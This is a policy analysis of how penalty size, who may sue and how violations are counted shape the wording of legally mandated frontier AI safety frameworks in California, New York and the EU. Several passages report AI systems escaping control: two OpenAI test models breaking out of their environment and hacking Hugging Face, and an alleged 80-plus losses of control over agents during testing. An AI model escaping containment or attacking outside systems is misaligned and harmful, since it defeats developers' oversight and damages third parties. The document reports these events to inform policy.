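# How enforcement design shapes the wording of mandated AI safety frameworks

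## Self-written safety frameworks and the laws that enforce them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that a developer of very capable AI models writes and publishes to explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from those models. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily. California now requires the largest developers to write one and follow it, New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union achieves a similar result through its AI Act and a voluntary code. Public authorities in all three jurisdictions can seek financial penalties from developers that don't meet their obligations.

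A developer that fears punishment may respond by keeping its promises or by writing promises that are hard to break. Its response depends partly on how lawmakers design the enforcement: how large the penalty is, who may sue, how a court or regulator judges a breach, and how much precision the law demands.

### What a framework contains

The laws concern a narrow set of very large risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,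 or evading the control of its developer or user. California's definition is nearly identical, and neither covers bias, copyright or everyday errors.

Most of a framework consists of if-then rules about such risks. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would be dangerous enough to need extra protection. It describes the tests for whether a model has reached it and the mitigations that follow if it has, such as filtering the model's answers, monitoring users more closely or delaying release. A security section covers how to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A governance section covers who in the company makes these decisions and who checks them.

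The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* turns this common outline into ten required topics. Beyond the parts above, a developer has to cover its use of outside assessors, its response to safety incidents, its criteria for updating the document, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. But the developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so on a literal reading, one that uses no outside assessors can cover that topic by saying so.

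### One clause in three versions

The same subject can produce very different promises. Take an invented clause about biological weapons:

- Precise version: "We will run our 200-question biological-weapons test on every new model before release. If a model scores 60% or more, we will not release it until an outside team has spent at least 300 hours attacking its safeguards and has reported in writing that it found no way past them."
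- Vague version: "We will test new models for dangerous biological capabilities as appropriate. Where a model significantly increases risk, we will apply proportionate safeguards before release."
- Weak version: "We will run our 200-question biological-weapons test on every new model and record the score in an internal file within 90 days after release."

Suppose a new model scores 64%. The developer's own staff attack the safeguards for 40 hours and find nothing, someone files the score, and the model goes on sale the next day. Under the precise version, this is a breach, and anyone with the score and the testing record can see it. Under the vague version, nobody can say whether it is a breach, because it is unclear whether a score of 64% "significantly" increases risk or whether 40 hours of in-house work is "proportionate". Under the weak version, the developer has fully complied.

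A commitment is precise if an outsider with the facts could tell from its wording whether the developer kept it, and vague if not. A weak commitment requires little of the developer, however exact the wording, and the weak version above is as checkable as the precise one. Vague wording doesn't imply careless practice. A conscientious developer might spend 500 hours on outside attacks under the vague version, but if a developer spent none, nobody could use the wording to show that it had broken its commitment.

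The "outsider with the facts" may have to be a public authority, because the state laws let developers redact parts of a published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A developer could redact a precise limit such as a 60% threshold, which a prosecutor could then enforce but a journalist could not check.

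### From voluntary documents to legal duties

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about managing severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regimes by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories and traces how later laws adopted the same measures. It reports that in the American states, the more demanding bills failed, while the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

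In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which critics had attacked for creating new liability for harms caused by AI and for requiring developers to build in a way to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework. The words "comply with" create a legal duty to follow one's own framework, which this report calls the adherence duty. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law lets the company choose its standards and methods and then holds it to them.

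Few companies count as large frontier developers. To qualify, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and its corporate group must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that only a few models had exceeded the computing threshold, and they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

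Several other duties surround the adherence duty:

- The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- With each new frontier model it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. A good-faith exception excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers statements only, so it does not by its terms excuse a failure to do what the framework promised.

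California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* imposes a civil penalty for breaches of these duties. It lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a separate violation. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General may bring the case.

After Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the legislature replaced its text with one that closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York wording asks for more precision, since a framework must describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" the ten topics, while a Californian framework "describes how" the developer approaches them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may write rules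 under it.

Illinois has since enacted a third law on the same template, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its requirements for a safety framework and a yearly independent audit both take effect on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the shared template as a de facto national standard, because developers operate nationwide. The federal government has been hostile to such laws, and CSIS notes that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

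The European route is less direct. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not mention a framework. The framework requirement is in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to writing and implementing a framework. A provider that does not sign the Code must show compliance by other means.

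These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out these powers article by article. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Act applies whichever is higher.

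The EU rules also cover more models and a broader range of harms than the American ones. The Act presumes systemic risk from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure, sets no minimum revenue, and lets the Commission designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. According to the Commission, as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as cybersecurity and loss of human control.

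In the table, adherence review means judging whether the developer did what its framework promises, and adequacy review means judging whether the framework itself is good enough, including whether it is precise enough. A private right of action lets people or organisations other than the government sue over a breach.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | EU: AI Act with Code of Practice |
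|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict a model's sale |
| Who may sue | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the act creates no private right of action | The Commission fines directly, without suing; anyone may send it a complaint |
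| Object of review | Mainly adherence, plus coverage of the ten topics | Mainly adherence, plus coverage of the ten topics "in detail" | Adherence and adequacy |
| Developers covered | Model above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue minimum |
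| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

### The author of the rule is the party it binds

Under SB 53, a developer writes the safety framework it must follow, so it can comply with the framework, break it, or rewrite it. Most rules do not give the people they bind that third option. A driver, for example, can obey or break the speed limit but cannot change it.

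In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a response to a field that moves too fast for fixed rules and in which companies hold much of the technical expertise. So the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and then checks their claims. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail a framework needs as it puts the law into practice.

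Every sentence in a framework informs the public and also exposes the developer to a penalty, so the more a developer says about what it will do, the greater its legal risk. If two developers did the same safety work and slipped in the same ways, but one had published the precise version of the biological-weapons clause and the other the vague version, the Attorney General would have a straightforward case against the first and a hard one against the second.

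The first public dispute under SB 53 is about a commitment OpenAI made itself. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law with its latest model releases. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. SB 53 separately requires a summary of risk assessments with each release, but only of those the developer conducts under its framework, so the framework's wording also determines how much the developer must disclose under that requirement.

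Conduct can escape a framework law entirely if none of the law's rules cover it. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident triggered none of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI afterwards asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and began rewriting its own framework. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*). That charge is much broader than the breach of a framework clause.

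### Four ways to respond

Suppose a developer has the precise version in its framework on the day the adherence duty takes effect. It has four options.

The company can comply better, as lawmakers hoped it would, by booking the outside team early, logging the hours and holding the release until the written report arrives.

A developer can make its safety framework vaguer at the next revision without changing its laboratory practices. The vaguer wording would make it harder to prove that the developer had failed to follow the framework.

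The developer can promise less by adopting the weak version. The new clause is easy to check and the developer will probably never break it, so a regulator who counted only breaches would find none. A reader who compares the old and new texts will notice the weaker promise, and the state laws require the developer to publish a justification if the change is material.

A developer can also move the 300-hour promise from the framework to an internal manual or a blog post, where the duty to adhere to the framework does not clearly apply. This still carries some legal risk. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk, wherever it says it, though a promise about the future that later lapses is harder to call false than a claim about the present. New York's law also defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and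 organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that a manual fitting that description is part of the framework, whatever its title. The developer would answer that the duty applies only to the document it published as its framework.

None of these edits proves a motive. A 200-question test becomes outdated as models improve, so a developer that replaces it with looser language may have stopped trusting the test. Developers can also mix the responses clause by clause, using precise wording where outside testing is cheap and vague wording where a failed test would delay a profitable release.

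## How to estimate what a precise commitment costs the developer

A developer can roughly calculate whether a precise or a vague version of a clause will cost it less. For example, if the developer would behave the same way under either version of the biological-weapons clause, the precise one raises its expected losses because a breach is easier to prove. But the precise version also removes any risk of a penalty for vagueness, and it lets customers and rivals see what the developer has promised, which may be worth something.

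### The inequality

Each symbol refers to one clause over one year:

- q is the chance that the developer departs from what the precise version requires, for example by releasing a model after 40 hours of in-house testing.
- d is the chance that an authority detects the departure and pursues it.
- w is the chance that the authority then proves a breach. It is higher for precise wording.
- F is the penalty.
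- K is any other loss that follows from a proved breach, such as a cancelled contract or a private lawsuit. Losses that the conduct would cause under either wording cancel out.
- r is the chance that an authority penalises the vague wording itself.
- B is the benefit of precision to the developer, including trust, customers and easier coordination with rivals.

Under the precise clause, the developer's expected loss is q × d × w(precise) × (F + K). Under the vague clause it is q × d × w(vague) × (F + K), plus rF. So precision pays when

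B + rF > q × d × [w(precise) − w(vague)] × (F + K)

The term rF does not depend on q or d, because an authority can object to a vague clause just by reading the published framework, even if the developer has behaved perfectly. The developer pays for a breach only if one occurs, someone finds out and a court agrees, so rF can exceed the right-hand side even when r is small.

### A worked example

In this illustration, q is 0.2, d is 0.3, and w is 0.9 for the precise clause and 0.2 for the vague one. K is zero, B is $10 million, and r is zero for now. The precise wording therefore adds 0.2 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points, to the developer's yearly chance of paying the penalty.

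If F is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, the precise wording adds $42,000 to the developer's expected losses. B is more than 200 times as large, so the developer gains from using the precise clause. An earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum, which a California Assembly analysis lists among the provisions lawmakers cut back. Even that maximum would have added only $420,000.

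Now suppose F is $1.5 billion, or 3% of a $50 billion turnover, which is roughly the EU maximum for a developer of that size. The precise wording adds $63 million, which is more than B, so the vague clause is now cheaper by $53 million.

If r is 0.05, the result reverses. The vague clause now carries an expected penalty of $75 million for its vagueness, which makes the precise clause $22 million cheaper. With the $1 million penalty, the same r adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of the vague clause.

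When K is zero, the inequality becomes B > (0.042 − r) × F. A larger penalty strengthens the case for precision if r is above 0.042 and weakens it if r is below 0.042. In the second case, precision stops being worthwhile once F exceeds B ÷ (0.042 − r), which is about $238 million when r is zero and about $455 million when r is 0.02. Raising the penalty therefore encourages precision only if vagueness also carries a high enough risk of being penalized.

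Better detection can lead a developer to choose vaguer wording. Suppose a regulator doubles d to 0.6, perhaps by attracting more whistleblowers. At the larger penalty, the precise clause would then add $126 million to expected losses. That is more than the $85 million total of B and rF, so the developer would switch to the vague clause.

The inputs are too uncertain for these results to serve as forecasts. If q could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, d from 0.1 to 0.6, and the gap in w from 0.4 to 0.8, their product could range from 0.002 to 0.192, or from $3 million to $288 million at the larger penalty. The calculation is more useful for finding which input would change the decision than for putting a price on a clause.

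### Finding values for the inputs

The developer's past conduct is the obvious basis for estimating q. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* breaks broad promises into criteria that an outsider can check, such as whether a company's bug bounty covers its flagship model. An analyst could break down old versions of a developer's framework in the same way and count how often the developer met each criterion. This would probably underestimate q, because the count would miss departures that never became public.

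A drafter can estimate w by giving several lawyers the clause and a set of facts, then counting how many find a breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give some reason to expect low values of w for existing frameworks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the median score was 18%. They concluded that vague wording made it hard to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. But the researchers were outsiders working from public documents, and a prosecutor who can demand internal records might do better.

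F should be the total that the developer expects to pay, which depends on how many violations a court would count. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. If a developer skips the same test on five models, a court might count one violation or five.

B is the hardest input to measure. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment (2026)*, firms that build products on an AI model bear safety-related costs, so the model's provider can charge them more for a safer one. This higher price is a benefit of safety, but precise wording accounts for part of it only if customers rely on the public framework to judge how safe the model is. A large customer could get the same promise in a private contract.

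Precision can also help rivals coordinate. A laboratory might accept 300 hours of outside testing if its competitors did the same, but if they commit only to "proportionate safeguards", it cannot tell whether they have promised as much.

### Becker on expected penalties

The right-hand side of the inequality comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person offends when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the offence brings income Y, and a court imposes a punishment worth f with probability p, the person's expected utility is

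p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is the value that the person places on a given income. Raising either p or f lowers this sum as long as more income is better than less, so offences fall.

A risk-neutral offender cares only about the expected fine, p × f, so a 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as much as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. A risk-averse offender reacts more to a percentage increase in the fine than to the same percentage increase in its probability, while a risk-seeking offender reacts more to the increase in probability.

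In the framework model, p is d × w and f is F + K. Becker takes the content of the law as given, so an offender can change the expected punishment only by changing its conduct. But a developer that writes its own rule can also lower w by rewording it. A higher penalty may then reduce the number of proved breaches without improving anyone's conduct.

Becker also suggests that judges and juries may become unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, in which case w would fall as F rose. A court might well hesitate to impose a $1.5 billion penalty over one missing test report, especially if the clause left room for doubt.

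### Craswell and Calfee on uncertain standards

Firms often cannot predict where a court will draw the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell worked out how this uncertainty affects a firm's level of care. Their journal article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* followed in 1986.

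In the working paper, a firm chooses a level of carelessness x, which brings it a gain g(x) and imposes an expected harm h(x) on others. A court later decides how much carelessness to permit, and the firm is liable if x exceeds that level, which happens with probability P(x). If liability means paying for the whole harm, the firm's expected profit is g(x) − P(x)h(x).

Let x* be the socially best level, where a little more carelessness would add exactly as much harm as gain. At that point, a small increase in carelessness changes the firm's profit at the rate

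[1 − P(x*)] × h′(x*) − P′(x*) × h(x*)

where the prime marks mean rates of change. The positive term arises because the firm may escape liability, so it doesn't bear the full cost of the extra harm. That is a reason to take too little care. The negative term arises because carelessness makes it more likely that the firm will have to pay at all, which is a reason to take more care than is socially best. Either term can be larger, so uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much.

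Calfee and Craswell show that this holds even when the court is equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. In their example, which assumes that a liable firm pays for all the harm, firms are most likely to take too little care when the best level of risk is close to zero. Catastrophic AI risk seems to fit that condition, but the state AI laws cap the penalty far below the full harm.

For a fixed fine, which is closer to the state laws, the paper's formula for the best amount is h′(x*) ÷ P′(x*), the expected harm added by a little more carelessness divided by the resulting increase in the chance of liability. If that carelessness adds $2 million of expected harm and raises the chance of liability by one percentage point, the best fine is $200 million. If a vaguer standard means the chance rises by only a tenth of a point, the best fine is $2 billion. A lawmaker who tolerates vague commitments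 therefore needs much larger fines to get the same care.

The chance of losing a case over "proportionate" safeguards would depend on what the developer had done, but the framework model treats that chance, w(vague), as a constant 0.2. Suppose the developer's 40 hours of in-house testing give it a 20% chance of losing, and 200 hours would cut that to 10%. With d at 0.3, the extra testing saves $45 million in expected penalties when F is $1.5 billion, but only $30,000 when F is $1 million. Under the precise clause, the developer has no legal reason to test for more than 300 hours. If the penalty is large and the court is willing to judge what is proportionate, the vague clause could therefore produce more testing than the precise one.

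The proofs assume risk-neutral firms with identical costs, conduct that varies continuously, and a standard set outside the firm. They do not imply that firms prefer uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large companies often dislike it. A firm gains nothing from exceeding an uncertain requirement by a wide margin, but it loses if the regulator disapproves. They say this is why sophisticated corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. *Probabilistic Compliance* likewise finds that lower legal uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions and greater private gains.

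A developer that values certainty should add that value to B. The amount depends on how courts read vague clauses. If courts might read "proportionate" strictly, a developer could prefer the safety of a specific number. If courts usually defer to the developer, the vague clause mainly protects it from losing in court.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content courts set afterwards. For example, a speed limit is a rule and a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because individuals have to work out what they require and courts have to apply them to past conduct. People's conduct is more likely to reflect a rule when they can cheaply determine how it applies to them.

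The precise biological-weapons clause works like a rule, and someone has to pay experts to choose the 200 questions, the 60% threshold and the 300 hours. The vague clause leaves the developer's staff to decide what is "proportionate" at each release. The cost of writing the precise clause should therefore be subtracted from B, and the value of the staff time it saves should be added. A company that releases many similar models can spread the drafting cost over all of them, but if the test becomes outdated after every release, the company has to pay for a new one each time.

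Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Page count is a poor measure of precision, because a ten-page list of factors to consider can still leave the outcome open, while "We will never release a model that scores 60% or more" is short and precise.

He analyzes how lawmakers, weighing costs across society, should choose between rules and standards. A developer writing its own framework has no such reason to count the court's costs. A vague clause that makes a case long and expensive for the prosecutor may benefit the developer, because the prosecutor is then less likely to bring the case. Vague wording may therefore lower d as well as w, which would make the true gap larger than the inequality implies.

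### When a developer can invest in compliance

The worked example holds q at 0.2 under both clauses, but a developer can spend money to lower it. Suppose a compliance programme costs $20 million a year and reduces q to 0.05. With F at $1.5 billion, the programme saves $60.75 million in expected penalties under the precise clause but only $13.5 million under the vague one, so the developer buys it only under the precise clause.

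The precise clause now costs $40.25 million in total, excluding B, and the vague one costs $18 million, so the gap has fallen from $63 million to about $22 million. While r is zero, investment can narrow the gap but can't reverse it, because the vague clause is less exposed at every level of compliance. With F at $1 million, the programme would save at most $40,500, and no developer would buy it for that saving alone.

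The best argument for large penalties is that, combined with precise wording, they make expensive safety work worth paying for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a compatible result, in which fines and audits raise safety investment but reduce the profits from using AI models, which might slow their adoption.

### Cautious lawyers and costly promises

A company's lawyers may give a possible penalty more weight than its expected value, because a lawyer who approves a precise clause may be blamed for a proved breach but get little credit for the trust the clause earned. Calfee and Craswell show in theory that risk aversion strengthens a liable firm's incentive to take extra care when it pays for the whole harm. But the firm in their model can adjust only its conduct, whereas a lawyer can change the wording of the commitment.

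When F is $1.5 billion and r is 0.05, a lawyer who gives no extra weight to the penalty for vagueness will choose the vague clause if they count each dollar of breach exposure as more than about $1.35. If F is $1 million instead, that threshold rises to almost $240. A lawyer who fears both penalties equally would choose the precise clause in both cases, so it matters whether the legal department regards a penalty for vagueness as a real threat.

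Fear of fines cannot easily explain why some frameworks became vaguer when no such penalties were in force. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 framework used "would" for commitments that the August version introduced with "may". One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example, but the revised version refers to "historical rates" instead. Both changes came before SB 53 took effect. The companies may have been preparing for the law, or they may have thought that the drawbacks of precision outweighed its benefits, in which case B was negative.

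For example, under the old version of Anthropic's framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic also describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks, in which its models pass most of the quick tests but the results don't make a strong case that the risk is high. In that zone, a clause that depends on a test score is still easy to enforce, but it may require expensive safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. If the clause depends on the actual level of risk, a breach is hard to prove however carefully the developer words the clause.

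If B is negative, a small penalty may not be enough to make precision worthwhile. For example, if precision costs the developer $5 million a year in lost flexibility, a $1 million penalty is too small, even if the authority is certain to punish vagueness. With F at $1.5 billion and r at 0.05, the developer still gains a net $7 million by being precise.

### Weak commitments

The inequality compares two clauses that ask for similar conduct, so it leaves out the third option of promising less. For the weak version of the biological-weapons clause, this example keeps w at 0.9 but assumes that q is only 0.01, because the developer would almost never miss the filing deadline. It also assumes that B is zero, because customers can see how little the clause requires. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each version after subtracting B, with q back at 0.2 for the first two.

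| Version of the clause | F = $1 million, r = 0 | F = $1.5 billion, r = 0 | F = $1.5 billion, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and demanding | Net gain of $9.9 million | $71 million | $71 million |
| Vague | $12,000 | $18 million | $93 million |
| Precise but weak | $2,700 | $4 million | $4 million |

At the larger penalty, punishing vagueness makes the demanding clause cheaper for the developer than the vague one, but the weak clause is still the cheapest, as it is when vagueness goes unpunished. To make the demanding clause cheaper than the weak one, an authority would need the power to review adequacy and about a 4.5% chance of imposing the same $1.5 billion penalty for weakness.

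## Setting the size of the penalty

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum penalty for failing to follow a safety framework varies more than a thousandfold by jurisdiction. It is $1 million per violation in California, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York, and $1.5 billion in the EU.

In both states the amount within these limits depends on the severity of the violation, and neither statute defines severity.

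### The maximums against developers' revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million about every 23 minutes. Even a developer that just meets the state laws' $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

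The European maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about eleven days' revenue, but companies with turnover below €500 million face a fixed maximum of €15 million. The Commission uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which makes a big difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that pace would put the maximum fine at $168 million, and a full year at the 2026 pace would raise it to about $2 billion.

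Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much a fine hurts a company. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so it would have to pay a $2 billion fine out of investors' money. A $1 million penalty would be tiny compared with either its revenue or its loss.

### What counts as one violation

Neither state law explains how to count violations, and the count can matter as much as the maximum penalty. Suppose a developer has the precise biological-weapons clause in its framework and in one year releases three models that score above 60%. For each model, it skips the 300 hours of outside attacks and the written report, then publishes a summary claiming it followed its framework. Both states treat a false statement about compliance as a violation in its own right.

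| Way of counting | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure and one repeated false statement | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| One failure and one false statement per model | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Two skipped steps and one false statement per model | 9 | $9 million | $25 million |

The New York figures assume that every violation after the first counts as "subsequent", even if the Attorney General brings them all in one case. If a court applied the higher sum only to violations that follow an earlier judgment, the New York figures could fall to the Californian ones.

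A prosecutor might also try to count each day that a model stays on sale as a separate breach. But the New York State Senate's text sets a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement about the developer's ownership and contacts. A developer would argue that legislators would have written a daily penalty for framework breaches too if they had wanted one.

The total could fall again if the violation was not severe. If the developer's own staff had spent 40 hours attacking each model and nobody was harmed, a court might impose a tenth of the maximum, or between $200,000 and $900,000 in California.

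In the EU, the number of breaches doesn't multiply the maximum in this way. The Commission would have to show that the provider had breached its duties under the AI Act, using the provider's failure to follow its framework as evidence. It would then base the fine on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. If it treated the three releases as one infringement by a company with a $50 billion turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion however many steps the company had skipped. Each extra failure would only give the Commission a reason to set the fine closer to that maximum.

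Real counts could be much higher than nine. In the November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a framework had promised to contain such agents, 80 losses of control could count as one violation or as 80. In both California and New York, the maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million. For 80 violations, it would be $80 million in California and $238 million in New York.

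The unit used to count violations also affects how a developer words its framework. If a court counts every broken promise separately, a developer can cut its exposure from ten penalties to one by replacing ten exact steps with a single sentence about "appropriate testing." Counting at most one violation per model release removes that reason to merge promises. However, a developer that has already missed one step on a model then adds no further violation by skipping the rest, although a court could treat the violation as more severe because of the extra failures. The model release still looks like the better unit for a lawmaker who wants detailed frameworks.

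### How the state maximums came down

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied its penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September 2025 hearing. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a developer at that threshold would have faced maximums of roughly $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

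SB 53 at first left the penalty amount blank. In July 2025 its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to a graduated scale, which the committee's July analysis sets out in full. By September, the bill no longer included that scale.

| Violation | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
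| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only the worst repeat violations. For an accidental and harmless breach, the maximum rose a hundredfold, and the developer lost its right to fix the first one without a penalty. A court can still set a small penalty for a small breach, but a developer's lawyer can no longer guarantee one.

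The public record gives little explanation for the final figure. The committee's September analysis lists the lower maximum among the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns" and describes the result as much more lenient than SB 1047. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff why the bill was amended, a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. Wiener told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch".

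The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to the penalty, writing that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error and would punish developers acting in good faith. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their complaint was stronger in September than it would have been in July, when the draft set a $10,000 penalty for late publication and let the developer correct the violation first. Anthropic supported the bill, including its monetary penalties, arguing that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

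Critics argued that the amount was trivial. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that $1 million for an event that kills or injures 50 people is $20,000 per person, and compared the figure with the nearly $5.7 trillion combined market value of the five companies it expected the law to cover. The per-person figure is misleading because SB 53 penalises a broken framework, a false statement or a missing report, not the deaths themselves. The comparison with market value is fairer because it concerns whether the companies would notice the penalty.

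The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Berman and Oberfield (2025) report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Governor Hochul pressed for much lower penalties after technology companies lobbied hard, and they call the resulting stakes "modest". Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill created broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is a reason to clarify the duties but doesn't explain a 90% cut in the penalties.

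Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties as part of aligning the two states' laws. Matching duties let a developer write one framework instead of two, but a developer that intends to comply finds nothing simpler when the penalties match as well.

### The case for a low maximum

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, and a low maximum penalty protects the information it produces. In the earlier cost model, with a $1 million penalty, the precise clause raised expected losses by only $42,000 a year. That gives a legal department little reason to remove numbers from a framework. The public can then read real thresholds and testing hours, and legislators can use them to write better rules later. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, described such requirements to the San Francisco Public Press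 as "evidence-generating policy".

A low maximum also limits the damage from mistakes. Nobody yet knows how courts will count violations or judge severity, and the tests that frameworks describe are changing quickly. If a court misreads a technical clause, a mistaken $1 million penalty does much less harm than a mistaken $1.5 billion one.

Developers may find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to comply. Suppose a company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, a new model would add 5% to that, and waiting for the outside team delays the release by a week. If the company never recovers the lost sales, the delay costs it about $65 million. Releasing the model early would save the company money even if it were certain to pay the $9 million that California could demand under the strictest count in the example above.

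### The case for a high maximum

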